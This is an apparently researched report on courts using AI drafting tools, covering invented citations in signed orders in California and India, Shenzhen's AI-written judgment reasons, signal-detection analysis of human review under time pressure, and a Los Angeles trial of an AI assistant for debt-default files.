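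About a year after the hearing, Torres's side first told the appeal court that the cases were invented. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was a "legitimate California Supreme Court case" and supplied more false details about it. She later admitted that it did not exist, and said she had assumed that someone had already vetted the citations because they were in the lower court's official record. The commissioner's signature had led even a lawyer to trust a blogger's claim. Bonar conceded that some of her false information may have come from AI tools, and the court fined her $5,000.

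The appeal court ruled that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses their discretion. It still upheld the order, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected. Misplaced trust explains the error better than haste, since nothing in the opinion suggests that the commissioner was short of time. The court later added a note that California's standard on verifying AI material seems to cover only AI that judges and their staff use. The court considered checking citations in the orders that lawyers submit equally important.

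In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a mother in Fresno asked for a protective order for her young son against his father. The father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a fictitious case and misstated the legal definition of abuse, treating fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement when it is only one of four alternatives. The mother's lawyer pointed out both mistakes, but the judge ruled for the father in a passage that reproduced the brief almost word for word, including the fictitious case and a missing space after a section symbol.

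The California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in May 2026, 17 months after the judge's tentative decision, and sent the case to a different judge. It did not find that AI had produced the fictitious case or explain why the judge had copied the passage. The judge may have been rushed or simply careless. The opposing lawyers found the error in time, but it still ended up in the ruling, which weakens the assumption that opposing lawyers will protect a court from invented law.

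### Trial orders in India

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, ruled on objections to a report about disputed land. The order cited four precedents, none of which existed. The losing side could not find them and challenged the order in the High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation.

The judge replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its citations were genuine, according to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026). (The legal database Indian Kanoon appears to have taken this title from an English case that the decision quotes.) When she searched law journals and official databases afterwards, she found nothing. This is the clearest example of misplaced trust among these cases. A few minutes' search before signing would have revealed the problem. One of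 the four citations, as the High Court reproduced it, also gives the year as 1071, which may be a typing error, but a careful reader would have questioned it.

The High Court accepted the explanation and upheld the order in January 2026. It reasoned that a decision is sound if the judge applied the right law correctly to the facts, even if the cited cases don't exist. The court would have intervened if the invented cases had led the judge to apply the wrong law.

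India's Supreme Court wrote in an interim order, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), that its concern was the process of adjudication and not the decision on the merits. The order described reliance on fake judgments as misconduct. The Court also told the trial court not to proceed on the basis of the land report for the time being. In May it asked the Bar Council of India to set up an expert committee on AI in court proceedings, according to Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). Shrivastava writes that a litigant had cited the fake judgments, but the High Court's account is more reliable because it comes from the judge's own report.

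The Supreme Court's approach gives judges a strong reason to check citations. But it may also discourage people from reporting their own errors, as may the accountability rule in India's draft regulations. The Vijayawada judge's frank answer is the only reason anyone knows how the mistake happened.

Invented cases are easier to find than real cases cited for propositions they do not contain. The latter problem was alleged in a dispute over 640 airline tickets, in which the trial court ordered Akasa Air's owner to pay a tour operator Rs 1.088 crore. On appeal, the owner argued that the judge had used AI to draft the judgment and had misattributed propositions to real Supreme Court decisions. Its lawyers prepared a table comparing the judgment with the decisions.

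In the Delhi High Court's *SNV Aviation Pvt Ltd versus ABS Tour and Travels* (2026), two judges wrote that, at first sight, the drafting of the trial court's judgment suggested AI may have been used. They could not yet tell whether it had been, or whether the trial judge had reviewed the text properly. They suspended the judgment on condition that the airline deposit Rs 20 lakh. They also found that the trial judge had wrongly awarded the full value of the tickets as lost profit, an error that could have been made without AI. An appeal judge who sees only the finished text may be unable to tell whether a mistake came from an AI tool or a person.

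### A chatbot's reply in an Argentine conviction

In June 2025, the court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. He appealed, mainly over the security camera evidence. While examining the trial judge's reasons, the appeal judges noticed a line just above the section on the defence's objections to this evidence. In English it reads, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

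The trial judgment reviewed in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) contained a line that looks like a chatbot's reply, pasted in along with the text it introduced. Proofreading should have caught it before the judge signed. The appeal judges treated the line as objective evidence that the trial judge had used generative AI. Neither side had raised the issue in the appeal, but in October 2025 the court annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial.

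News of the annulment spread, but Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, revoked it on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The two courts disagreed about what an appeal should examine. The appeal court held that it was not enough for the judgment to appear to give reasons, because nobody could adequately verify how the judge had arrived at them. The highest court replied that an appeal examines the reasons a judge states, not the tools the judge used to prepare them. A judge's deliberations are secret, and a judge doesn't have to account for the material considered along the way.

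Chubut's binding rules on judges' use of AI require effective human control and critical review of the output. The highest court confirmed that judges must follow these rules, but held that a breach invalidates a judgment only if the defendant shows a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm. It sent the case back to the appeal court for new judges to decide the defence's original objections.

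The highest court's concern was reasonable because a single leftover sentence doesn't prove that the tool decided anything. The word "re-edited" suggests that someone asked it to rework an existing passage, so the judge may have decided the point and used the tool only to tidy the wording. An automatic annulment would also have put the victims through another trial over what might have been only formatting.

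However, the ruling leaves defendants with little protection. The court required real human control before the judgment, but it also accepted that nobody may examine how the judge deliberated. If a judge signs an AI draft unread and the draft gives coherent reasons, an appeal court that looks only at those reasons can't tell. The leftover line shows that the final proofreading failed, but it is unknown whether the trial judge was in a hurry or trusted the tool too much.

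### Errors that nobody notices

People caught these errors because each left a trace, such as a case that a lawyer could not find, a quotation that a party disowned or a chatbot's reply. A draft that omits the homeowner's payment, or that anchors the judge on the wrong question, leaves no such trace. The parties would see that the judge weighed the evidence badly, but judges also do that without AI.

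Researchers can't calculate an error rate from the known incidents because most courts don't record or disclose how many rulings judges prepared with AI or how many of those rulings contained errors. Ten discovered mistakes could be all the mistakes in 100,000 AI-assisted rulings, or a tenth of the mistakes in 1,000 rulings. The incidents also overrepresent citations to invented cases, which are the easiest errors to prove, and disputes in which someone could afford a lawyer to look for errors.

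### Large-scale drafting in Shenzhen

Chinese courts have gone further with AI drafting than the courts described so far. The Asia Business Daily reported in *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* that a court in Suzhou tested a system in 2023 that drafted rulings in disputes over loans, employment and housing leases. The court claimed 70% accuracy. That figure predates current models, and it isn't clear whether it was a share of drafts, sentences or outcomes. If three in ten drafts contained an error, a judge who received 20 drafts a day would have had to find the six faulty ones.

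The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, in southern China, systematically uses a large language model to write the reasons for judgments. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, called this arguably the first such use in the world. They describe a version of decide-first work in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them to produce the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last.

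The Shenzhen pattern gives the judge a conclusion to compare with the draft, but that conclusion is only initial, and the judge has to remain willing to change it. Reading a page of persuasive reasons for a first impression may make the judge more certain of it, even though the model wrote those reasons because the judge had chosen that result.

Judges in Shenzhen processed 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with the system's help, according to the court's own figures, reported in Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The system is now spreading to courts in dozens of other cities. The rise in Shenzhen was far above the national average, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*, so something unusual probably happened there. But comparing two years can't separate the effect of the AI from changes in the kinds of cases, the number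 of staff or the pressure to close files.

A judge who handles 50% more cases in the same working hours has a third less time for each, so a case that used to get four hours would get two hours and 40 minutes. This would be harmless if the tool had taken over 80 minutes of typing, but worrying if the judge used to spend some of that time reading the evidence. The court's figure is consistent with either explanation.

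Courts on the southern island of Hainan also report saving time with AI drafting, 70% on written judgments and 90% on procedural documents, according to Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government (2025). Neither these percentages nor Shenzhen's headline figure measures accuracy, and a court could report a 90% saving because its judges had stopped reading the drafts. The figures also don't show how many drafts judges signed unchanged, how much they rewrote, or how many errors an appeal court later found.

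Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, told the regional news site Newsgd that judges are responsible for reviewing and modifying the AI's documents and that the system makes the whole process traceable. If the system stores each draft alongside the signed judgment, the court may already have the data to calculate how often judges change the drafts. A high rate of unchanged drafts could mean that the model writes well or that judges are not reading the drafts, so someone would also have to check a sample for errors.

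### The argument for supervised drafting

In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, cites her own workload to argue for considering these tools. She writes that she has about 930 civil cases and one-third of a research attorney, whom she shares with two other assignments. Her informal survey found that judges in similar courts may have close to 1,000 cases or more. She writes that a federal district judge may have around 350 cases and typically has several law clerks.

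If Schwartz and a full-time research attorney each worked 1,600 hours a year, Schwartz would have about an hour and 43 minutes a year for each open case, and her share of the attorney's time would add 34 minutes. Many cases settle and need little from a judge, so contested cases get more time. But she can't give every draft the successive readings that Wingate and Neals described as standard in their chambers.

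Schwartz expects the pressure on courts to grow because AI makes it cheaper for lawyers and people without lawyers to write legal documents, which will probably lead to more lawsuits and motions. She sees two ways to respond. The state can pay for more judges and staff, which she says California needs regardless of AI, or courts can use what she calls "adjudicative AI", including tools that propose analyses and rulings. She does not endorse the second option, but she wants courts to debate it openly and set conditions because pilots are already under way.

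She sets demanding conditions. The public should know what the tools can do and what limits apply to them, and a tool should draw only on the case record and the relevant law. Courts should use only tools validated for the specific task, and should keep measuring accuracy, appeal outcomes, unequal effects on different groups and the judges' workload. Review must be genuine, and a human judge must take responsibility for every decision. In an author's note, she disclosed that she used legal AI tools for the article and checked the authorities herself.

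The best argument for supervised drafting is that judges in busy courts seldom write every order carefully themselves. In San Diego, the court signed an order that the losing party's lawyer had written, which cited two invented cases. A tool that worked only from the record and a genuine legal database would probably not have cited *Twigg*. Unlike a party's lawyer, it would also have had no client to favour. A judge can check all of a routine order granting an unopposed extension of time in a minute or two, and such an order contains little reasoning for the tool to distort.

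The argument is weaker for contested rulings. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with technology that people don't fully understand and that is known to hallucinate. Supporters can point to supervision as the safeguard, but genuine review takes time, and Schwartz is considering the tools because judges have too little of it. If a draft saves her an hour on a contested motion, she could spend 40 minutes checking the record and still save 20. With some 930 cases open, she would also have good reason to spend the whole hour on the next case.

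## How a check finds errors, and what time pressure does to it

A reviewer who checks an AI output has to decide whether something in it is wrong, usually without being certain. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes between reviewers' ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to object. Courts need both, but telling reviewers to be careful may change only their readiness to object.

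### Hits, misses and false alarms

A check can have four results:

| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer objects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The reviewer accepts** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Suppose a tool summarises 1,000 debt collection files and makes an error in 100 of the summaries. A court attorney objects to 60 of the flawed summaries, missing the other 40, and also objects to 90 of the 900 sound ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. If the attorney corrects every error found, the catch rate is also 60%.

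Langer and colleagues call the ability to detect errors sensitivity. They call the tendency to report an error, given the same evidence, response bias. Response bias amounts to a threshold, meaning how strong the signs of an error must be before the reviewer objects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

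sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The attorney therefore has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 0.5. A sensitivity of 0 would mean the attorney objected to sound summaries as often as to flawed ones. A threshold above 0 means the attorney leans towards accepting summaries.

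### What an instruction to be sceptical can change

If the court tells its attorneys to be sceptical of AI but gives them no more time, documents or training, the instruction may lower the threshold without changing sensitivity. At the same sensitivity, raising the hit rate to 80% would raise the false-alarm rate to about 24%. The attorney would catch 20 more errors but raise 130 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to resolve, resolving them would take more than an hour and a half for every extra error caught.

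That trade-off may be worth making if a missed error means that someone has to pay a debt the company sued over too late, but it may not be if the errors are misspelt street names. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, makes a similar point about risk scores. Choosing the score at which a defendant counts as high-risk trades one kind of error for another, and the review calls that choice normative, not empirical.

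Raising sensitivity would catch more errors without more false alarms, but it requires better evidence or a better-prepared reviewer. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, successful monitoring requires that the signs of a problem be accessible, observable and timely, and that the person be able to notice them. The signs of an omission are usually not accessible. In the 55-page debt file, nothing in the summary shows that the last payment is missing, so an attorney who reads only the summary has a sensitivity close to 0 for that error. A more sceptical attorney would only reject more summaries at random.

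A warning can raise sensitivity if it prompts the reviewer to open the file, which takes time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. One experiment tested a general message that the AI could be wrong, with no figure for how often. These experiments are evidence that warnings can help, but people who follow fewer wrong suggestions may also reject more right ones.

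Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the EU for relying on suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias, because the bias also has organisational causes that suppliers don't control. They add that automation bias would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased result would have been. Courts that want to measure sensitivity have the same problem, so they need a set of outputs whose errors they already know.

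The threshold for objecting also depends on how much work an objection takes. In a dissertation on how people label data for machine learning, Beck observed that people corrected fewer machine-made labels when flagging an error meant supplying the right value. A judge faces much more work than that when rejecting a draft means writing a new order.

Benk and Miller showed that software can shift a threshold without changing sensitivity. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, and the shift was largest when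 the recommendation came with an explanation.

Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold. In a court, this could mean that an experienced judge spots more errors than a new clerk but is just as likely to lower their standard of proof after seeing a recommendation. However, the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and their threshold applied to the theme, not to the AI system's errors. The experiment also didn't test the effect of telling participants to be sceptical.

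### How many errors survive

The number of errors that get past review depends on three quantities:

errors that survive = files × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 1,000 files, an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 60%, 40 errors survive. To see what time does to this number, suppose that an attorney searching a flawed file has the same chance of finding the error in every minute. The catch rate then follows a simple curve:

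catch rate = 1 − exp(−t/T)

Here t is the number of minutes spent checking each file, and T is the average time it would take to find an error if the attorney never gave up. This is an illustration, not an established law for court files, and T would depend on the type of error. An attorney can find out in a minute that a case was invented but might need ten to discover that a real one was misdescribed.

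Suppose T is five minutes. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file catches 86% of the 100 errors and misses about 14. A reviewer who spends four minutes catches 55% and misses about 45. The shorter check saves the court 100 hours across the 1,000 files but misses 31 more errors, or roughly one for every three hours saved.

The first minutes of a check find the most errors. Five minutes per file would find 63 errors, the next five another 23, and the five after that only 9. A court therefore has a reason to limit checking time, but taking minutes from a short check misses many more errors than taking the same number from a long one. An average can also hide missed errors. If the attorney spends six minutes on half the files and two on the rest, the average is still four, but about 49 errors remain, compared with 45 if every file gets four minutes.

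The curve is optimistic because it assumes that the attorney can eventually find every error. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors are omissions. An attorney who only compares the summary's sentences with their sources will miss all 30, however long the check takes. A ten-minute check then leaves about 39 errors instead of 14, and an hour per file still leaves 30.

### When a checked output saves time

A tool saves time only if reading, checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the task unaided. Suppose an attorney needs 20 minutes to prepare a short memo on a debt file. With a tool, the attorney spends two minutes reading the draft and ten checking it. Leaving corrections aside, the tool saves eight minutes per file, but it would save none if the check took 18 minutes.

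What happens next depends on how the court uses the saving. Unaided, the attorney would need 333 hours for 1,000 files. The court could keep the ten-minute check and use the spare time to handle more files. But it might also see the higher output, set a new target and leave less time for each check. With the same error rate and search curve as before, the results would be:

| Files handled in 333 hours | Minutes per file | Minutes spent checking | Errors that survive | Share of all files |
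|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 6 | 75 | 3.0% |
| 3,333 | 6 | 4 | 150 | 4.5% |

Doubling the number of files from 1,667 to 3,333 increases the number of errors the attorney misses more than sixfold, because there are twice as many flawed files and the attorney misses a larger share of them. A court that reported only the number of files would appear to be making steady progress even as more errors went uncaught.

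Attorneys make mistakes without AI too, so a fair comparison needs their unaided error rate. If 2% of the memos they wrote alone were wrong, using the tool with a ten-minute check would reduce errors, but using it with a six-minute check would increase them. Clearing a queue also has value, since waiting three years for a correct judgment harms a litigant. A court can weigh that benefit against added errors only if it counts errors as well as cases.

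### Why a better tool can lower the catch rate

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is partly rational. Suppose an odd-looking date appears five times as often in flawed summaries as in sound ones. If 10% of summaries are flawed, one with an odd date has a 36% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is 5%. An attorney may therefore reasonably investigate an odd date at the higher error rate but move on at the lower one.

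*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard theory, in which the best threshold depends on how probable an error is. In its usual form, a reviewer should object when the strength of the evidence exceeds this value:

(share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The ratio of correct to wrong outputs is 9 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. If the consequences of a wrong decision stay the same, the reviewer should demand evidence 11 times as strong before objecting to an output from the more accurate tool.

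Some deference to a good tool is therefore rational. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses the same theory to conclude that a person should need less evidence to agree with a detection system than to contradict it. That calculation assumes the person knows how reliable the system is and still examines the evidence. An attorney who stops opening the file goes beyond this kind of deference, because sensitivity falls as well.

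*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how people who oversee reliable systems tend to become complacent and fail to notice when the systems go wrong. After 200 accurate summaries, an attorney may find it hard to search the next one as carefully as the first. A reviewer who approves everything from a tool with a 2% error rate is right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy would not reveal the complacency.

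Experience with the tool can make this worse. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, built a mathematical model in which judges follow a tool less often as they see it make more mistakes. The judges in the model learn when the tool was wrong, but a court attorney rarely hears about an error they missed. If a tool errs in 10% of files and the attorney catches 55% of the errors, the tool appears to err in only 5.5% of files. An attorney who checks less will see fewer errors, and so may trust the tool more. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

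A lower catch rate can still leave fewer errors if the tool makes fewer to begin with. Suppose a court's tool errs in 10% of files and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, which leaves 20 errors in every 1,000 files. The court then switches to a more accurate tool. If the new tool errs in 2% of files and reviewers catch only 40% of those errors, 12 survive. If it errs in 5% and they catch half, 25 survive, which is more than before even though the new tool makes half as many errors.

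A court can judge the new tool by comparing its error rate with the old rate of errors left after review, here 2%. If the new tool's rate is below 2%, it leaves fewer errors even if nobody checks its work. If the rate is higher, the result depends on the reviewers. With a 5% error rate, for example, they would have to catch at least 60% of the errors to match the old result. These comparisons assume the number of files stays the same. If the court processes twice as many because the tool is better, the 12 errors become 24. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since better models will probably eliminate the obvious ones first.

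### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Most research on automation bias among professionals comes from medicine and aviation. In a 2012 review of health care studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", cases of over-reliance in the strict sense, where a wrong suggestion from software replaces a judgement that was right beforehand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11%. The 2012 review linked time pressure to greater reliance on software in theory, but some experiments have found that people rely on automation more when they are short of time, and others that they rely on it less.

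Rosbach and colleagues tested the question on 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system, a working model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

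On average, the AI system reduced the error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had correctly placed a sample above or below an important 25% cut-off switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI system corrected an expert's mistake about the cut-off in only 29 cases.

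The 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI system was right. It therefore understates how often a wrong AI estimate misled an expert who had been right, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the share of AI errors that experts caught.

The countdown didn't make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but it did seem to make them worse. Their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, though with so few cases the difference could be partly chance. There is firmer evidence that the countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

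This is the best of these experiments for judging how a deadline affects professionals, but tissue images differ from legal files. The experts had all the evidence in a single picture, whereas an attorney may have to find one date in 55 pages. The experts could also move partway towards the AI estimate. An attorney who recommends granting or refusing a judgment can't do that, so greater reliance on AI in a court might produce more wrong decisions instead of larger errors. The researchers note that pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. The same is true of courts, where an attorney can take longer over one file by taking time from another.

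Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had earlier analysed what appears to be the same experiment to study a different problem. They found that experts followed the AI system more closely when it repeated their own mistaken first estimate. Judges who decide before they ask for a draft may likewise become surer of a wrong decision if the tool agrees with it. In the experiment, time pressure unexpectedly weakened this effect, even though it increased reliance on the AI system overall. The researchers also cite a study of legal judgment in which time pressure increased people's tendency to favour what they already believed, so the effect of a deadline may depend on the task.

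### Puzzles with the answer shown first

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which laypeople solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some participants saw the AI system's recommendation and explanation before they answered, and some saw them only after giving a first answer. Others had no AI help or a mixture of the three arrangements.

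In the larger of two experiments, researchers randomly assigned some of the 316 participants to work under time pressure. When the recommendation came first, these participants over-relied on it more and answered faster than with the other arrangements. People without time pressure showed no such difference. Courts have most reason to worry about this pattern, since a summary or draft order normally reaches reviewers before they have read the file.

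The other experiment, with 159 people, switched time pressure on and off every five minutes and gave less clear results. People changed how they worked when the time pressure began, and they kept working in much the same way after it ended. If reviewers behave similarly, clearing a backlog would not by itself restore careful checking. But twenty minutes of puzzles is weak evidence about habits that a clerk forms over a year.

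The researchers could also use a person's behavior in the first half of a session to predict whether they would over-rely on the AI in the second. In the larger experiment, people who rarely over-relied did better with a mixture of AI help than either the AI system alone or people without help, but people who over-relied did not. A court's average catch rate could therefore hide large differences between its reviewers.

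Neither experiment used lawyers, and a puzzle has one right answer that anyone can derive from the rules on the screen. A law clerk has more knowledge to use in challenging the tool, but must also search a much longer text. Judges may also be harder to influence than people in a laboratory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing.

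### Checking answers that are usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a situation closer to legal research. They asked 192 people recruited online to answer difficult questions with help from a language model, after telling them that the model was usually but not always right. Each person answered one question on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

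The participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all its answers.

The reported numbers also allow a rough estimate of how well participants checked the model's answers. Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer, and 72 of them still ended up with the right one, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.6, less than half that of the attorney in the earlier example. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones.

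Even 37.5% slightly overstates how well the participants did. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had changed its position and argued for the right answer. In 40, the participants had drawn contradictory information from the model, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. The rest included slips and lucky guesses.

Half the participants also saw arguments from the model for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong.

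Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and the researchers did not vary the time, so the results can't show the effect of a deadline. The results probably understate what a court attorney would catch, because an attorney knows some law and can open the cited cases. The models were also much weaker than current ones, which make fewer mistakes but may produce more persuasive arguments for them.

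In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who could research the AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A clerk who uses extra time to look for cases that support the memo could likewise become more certain of a mistake. The search curve doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that every extra minute gives a reviewer another chance to find the error.

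## A controlled test of AI-assisted review in Los Angeles

In a study published in June 2026, Worledge and colleagues used real court files, for which tissue images, puzzles and quiz questions are only rough substitutes. The files came from the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States. The team, mostly computer scientists and legal scholars at Stanford University, first audited default judgments that the court had already granted in debt collection cases. It then built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, and timed law students as they checked requests for judgment with and without it.

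### Four minutes for 55 pages

Only 6% of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond, so the companies in these cases, known as debt buyers, rarely face an opponent who could point out a mistake. California law requires debt buyers to prove certain facts even when nobody contests the claim, and the court's research attorneys check for that proof. Stanford's Rhode Center, which runs the project with the court, says Los Angeles is already a national leader for having staff do this, so many other American courts presumably check less.

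The attorneys receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend an average of four minutes on each, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages, or about 4.4 seconds a page. Worledge and colleagues estimated the four minutes from the number of requests per week and the attorney hours set aside for them, not by timing attorneys at work.

At that pace, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, a little more than one full-time attorney can work. The law students who audited the files for the study averaged 14.1 minutes per file. Spending that long on every request would take 7,050 hours a year and require about three more attorneys. Experienced attorneys would probably be faster than students, so a thorough check might take less time.

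The workload is also growing. Debt filings in St. Louis County, Missouri, nearly doubled from 2019 to 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), and collections cases in Los Angeles have risen since 2022. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, said that each extra lawsuit now costs debt buyers less and that "courts are choking on these cases." If requests in Los Angeles rose to 40,000 and the attorneys' hours stayed the same, they would have three minutes for each request.

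### Judgments the court should have refused

The audit covered 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three research assistants independently checked each file against guidelines the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. The majority view counted as the right answer.

They found that 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment. In some of these, the company had sued too late or had not filed an essential document. In 10% of the cases, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32% the company should have corrected its paperwork first. A case could have more than one of these problems, so the percentages can't be added.

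If 4% of 30,000 requests have a major defect, about 1,200 people a year could lose cases that the court should have thrown out. The estimate is rough because 4% of the sample is only about eight cases. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

The team drew part of the sample at random from all requests for default judgment, whatever the outcome, so these cases also show how the court handled incoming requests. The court rejected none of them for failing the requirements, although six had major defects. Worledge and colleagues give the size of this group as 96 in one place and 92 in another, but either way a little over 6% had major defects.

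The court therefore caught none of the six, which is worrying, but the sample is very small. A court that normally caught a third of major defects would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time. The attorneys may not have been responsible for every miss, because the judge makes the final decision. The audit also used the requirements that the court was checking in September 2025, which may have been stricter than those it applied when it granted the judgments. That could explain some of the paperwork errors, but it is unlikely to explain a judgment on a claim filed after the four-year deadline.

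Los Angeles is probably not unusual. Pew Charitable Trusts cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that courts may not examine debt buyers' documents thoroughly, even where the law requires the documents. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 requiring their courts to confirm that such documents are accurate and authentic, which will take the courts time.

### How the Default Assistant checks a file

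The Default Assistant first converts the file into text, using software that can read scanned pages and keep tables intact. It stores the text page by page in a database that it can search by meaning. For each legal question, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment, it retrieves the pages that seem most relevant, either four or ten depending on the question.

A large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer the question. The tool searches the original file for each one, replacing the model's version with the file's exact words if it finds a match and discarding it otherwise. The model uses the remaining quotations to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with citations. Before deciding, the reviewer can open each cited page, with the passage highlighted where possible.

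In one example the researchers published, the tool checks whether the company stated when the debtor last paid. It answers yes and quotes a sentence on page 2 of the complaint that gives the date as 4 December 2022. A reviewer can confirm this in seconds. Separate questions cover whether the evidence supports the date and whether the company sued in time.

Matching quotations to the file should stop nearly all invented quotations, but it can't recover a page the search missed. The tool flags a requirement when it finds too little evidence, so a missed page will often cause a false alarm, which the attorney can clear up by opening the file. A missed page that contradicts the other evidence is more dangerous. Suppose the complaint and a sworn declaration both date the last payment to 2022, but the search missed an account statement that dates it to 2018. The tool could mark the requirement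 as satisfied and cite accurate quotations. The researchers say such search failures were rare in the 20 files they used to develop the tool.

The Default Assistant works through a fixed list of questions, so it can't silently leave out the last payment as a summary can. But the list doesn't help catch problems that aren't on it.

### The trial

The researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, designed with a research attorney from the court who specialises in default judgments. The students practised on real files and kept printed reference materials. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant, in separate rooms, and neither group knew what the other was doing. Both groups used a website with the same list of requirements, links to the files and countdown clock, but only the group with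 the Default Assistant saw its recommendations.

Each student received 12 randomly assigned cases and had up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website recorded any unanswered requirement as satisfied. The researchers compared the answers with the research assistants' majority view.

The results cover 408 evaluations, 204 in each group, drawn from 168 files. Sixty-six people reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 evaluations, but Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference.

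Students judged about 94% of requirements correctly with the tool and about 88% without it, an average difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement with the tool. Both differences were statistically significant. Based on the published figures, a case took about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. Students were slightly more confident in their answers with the tool, but that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

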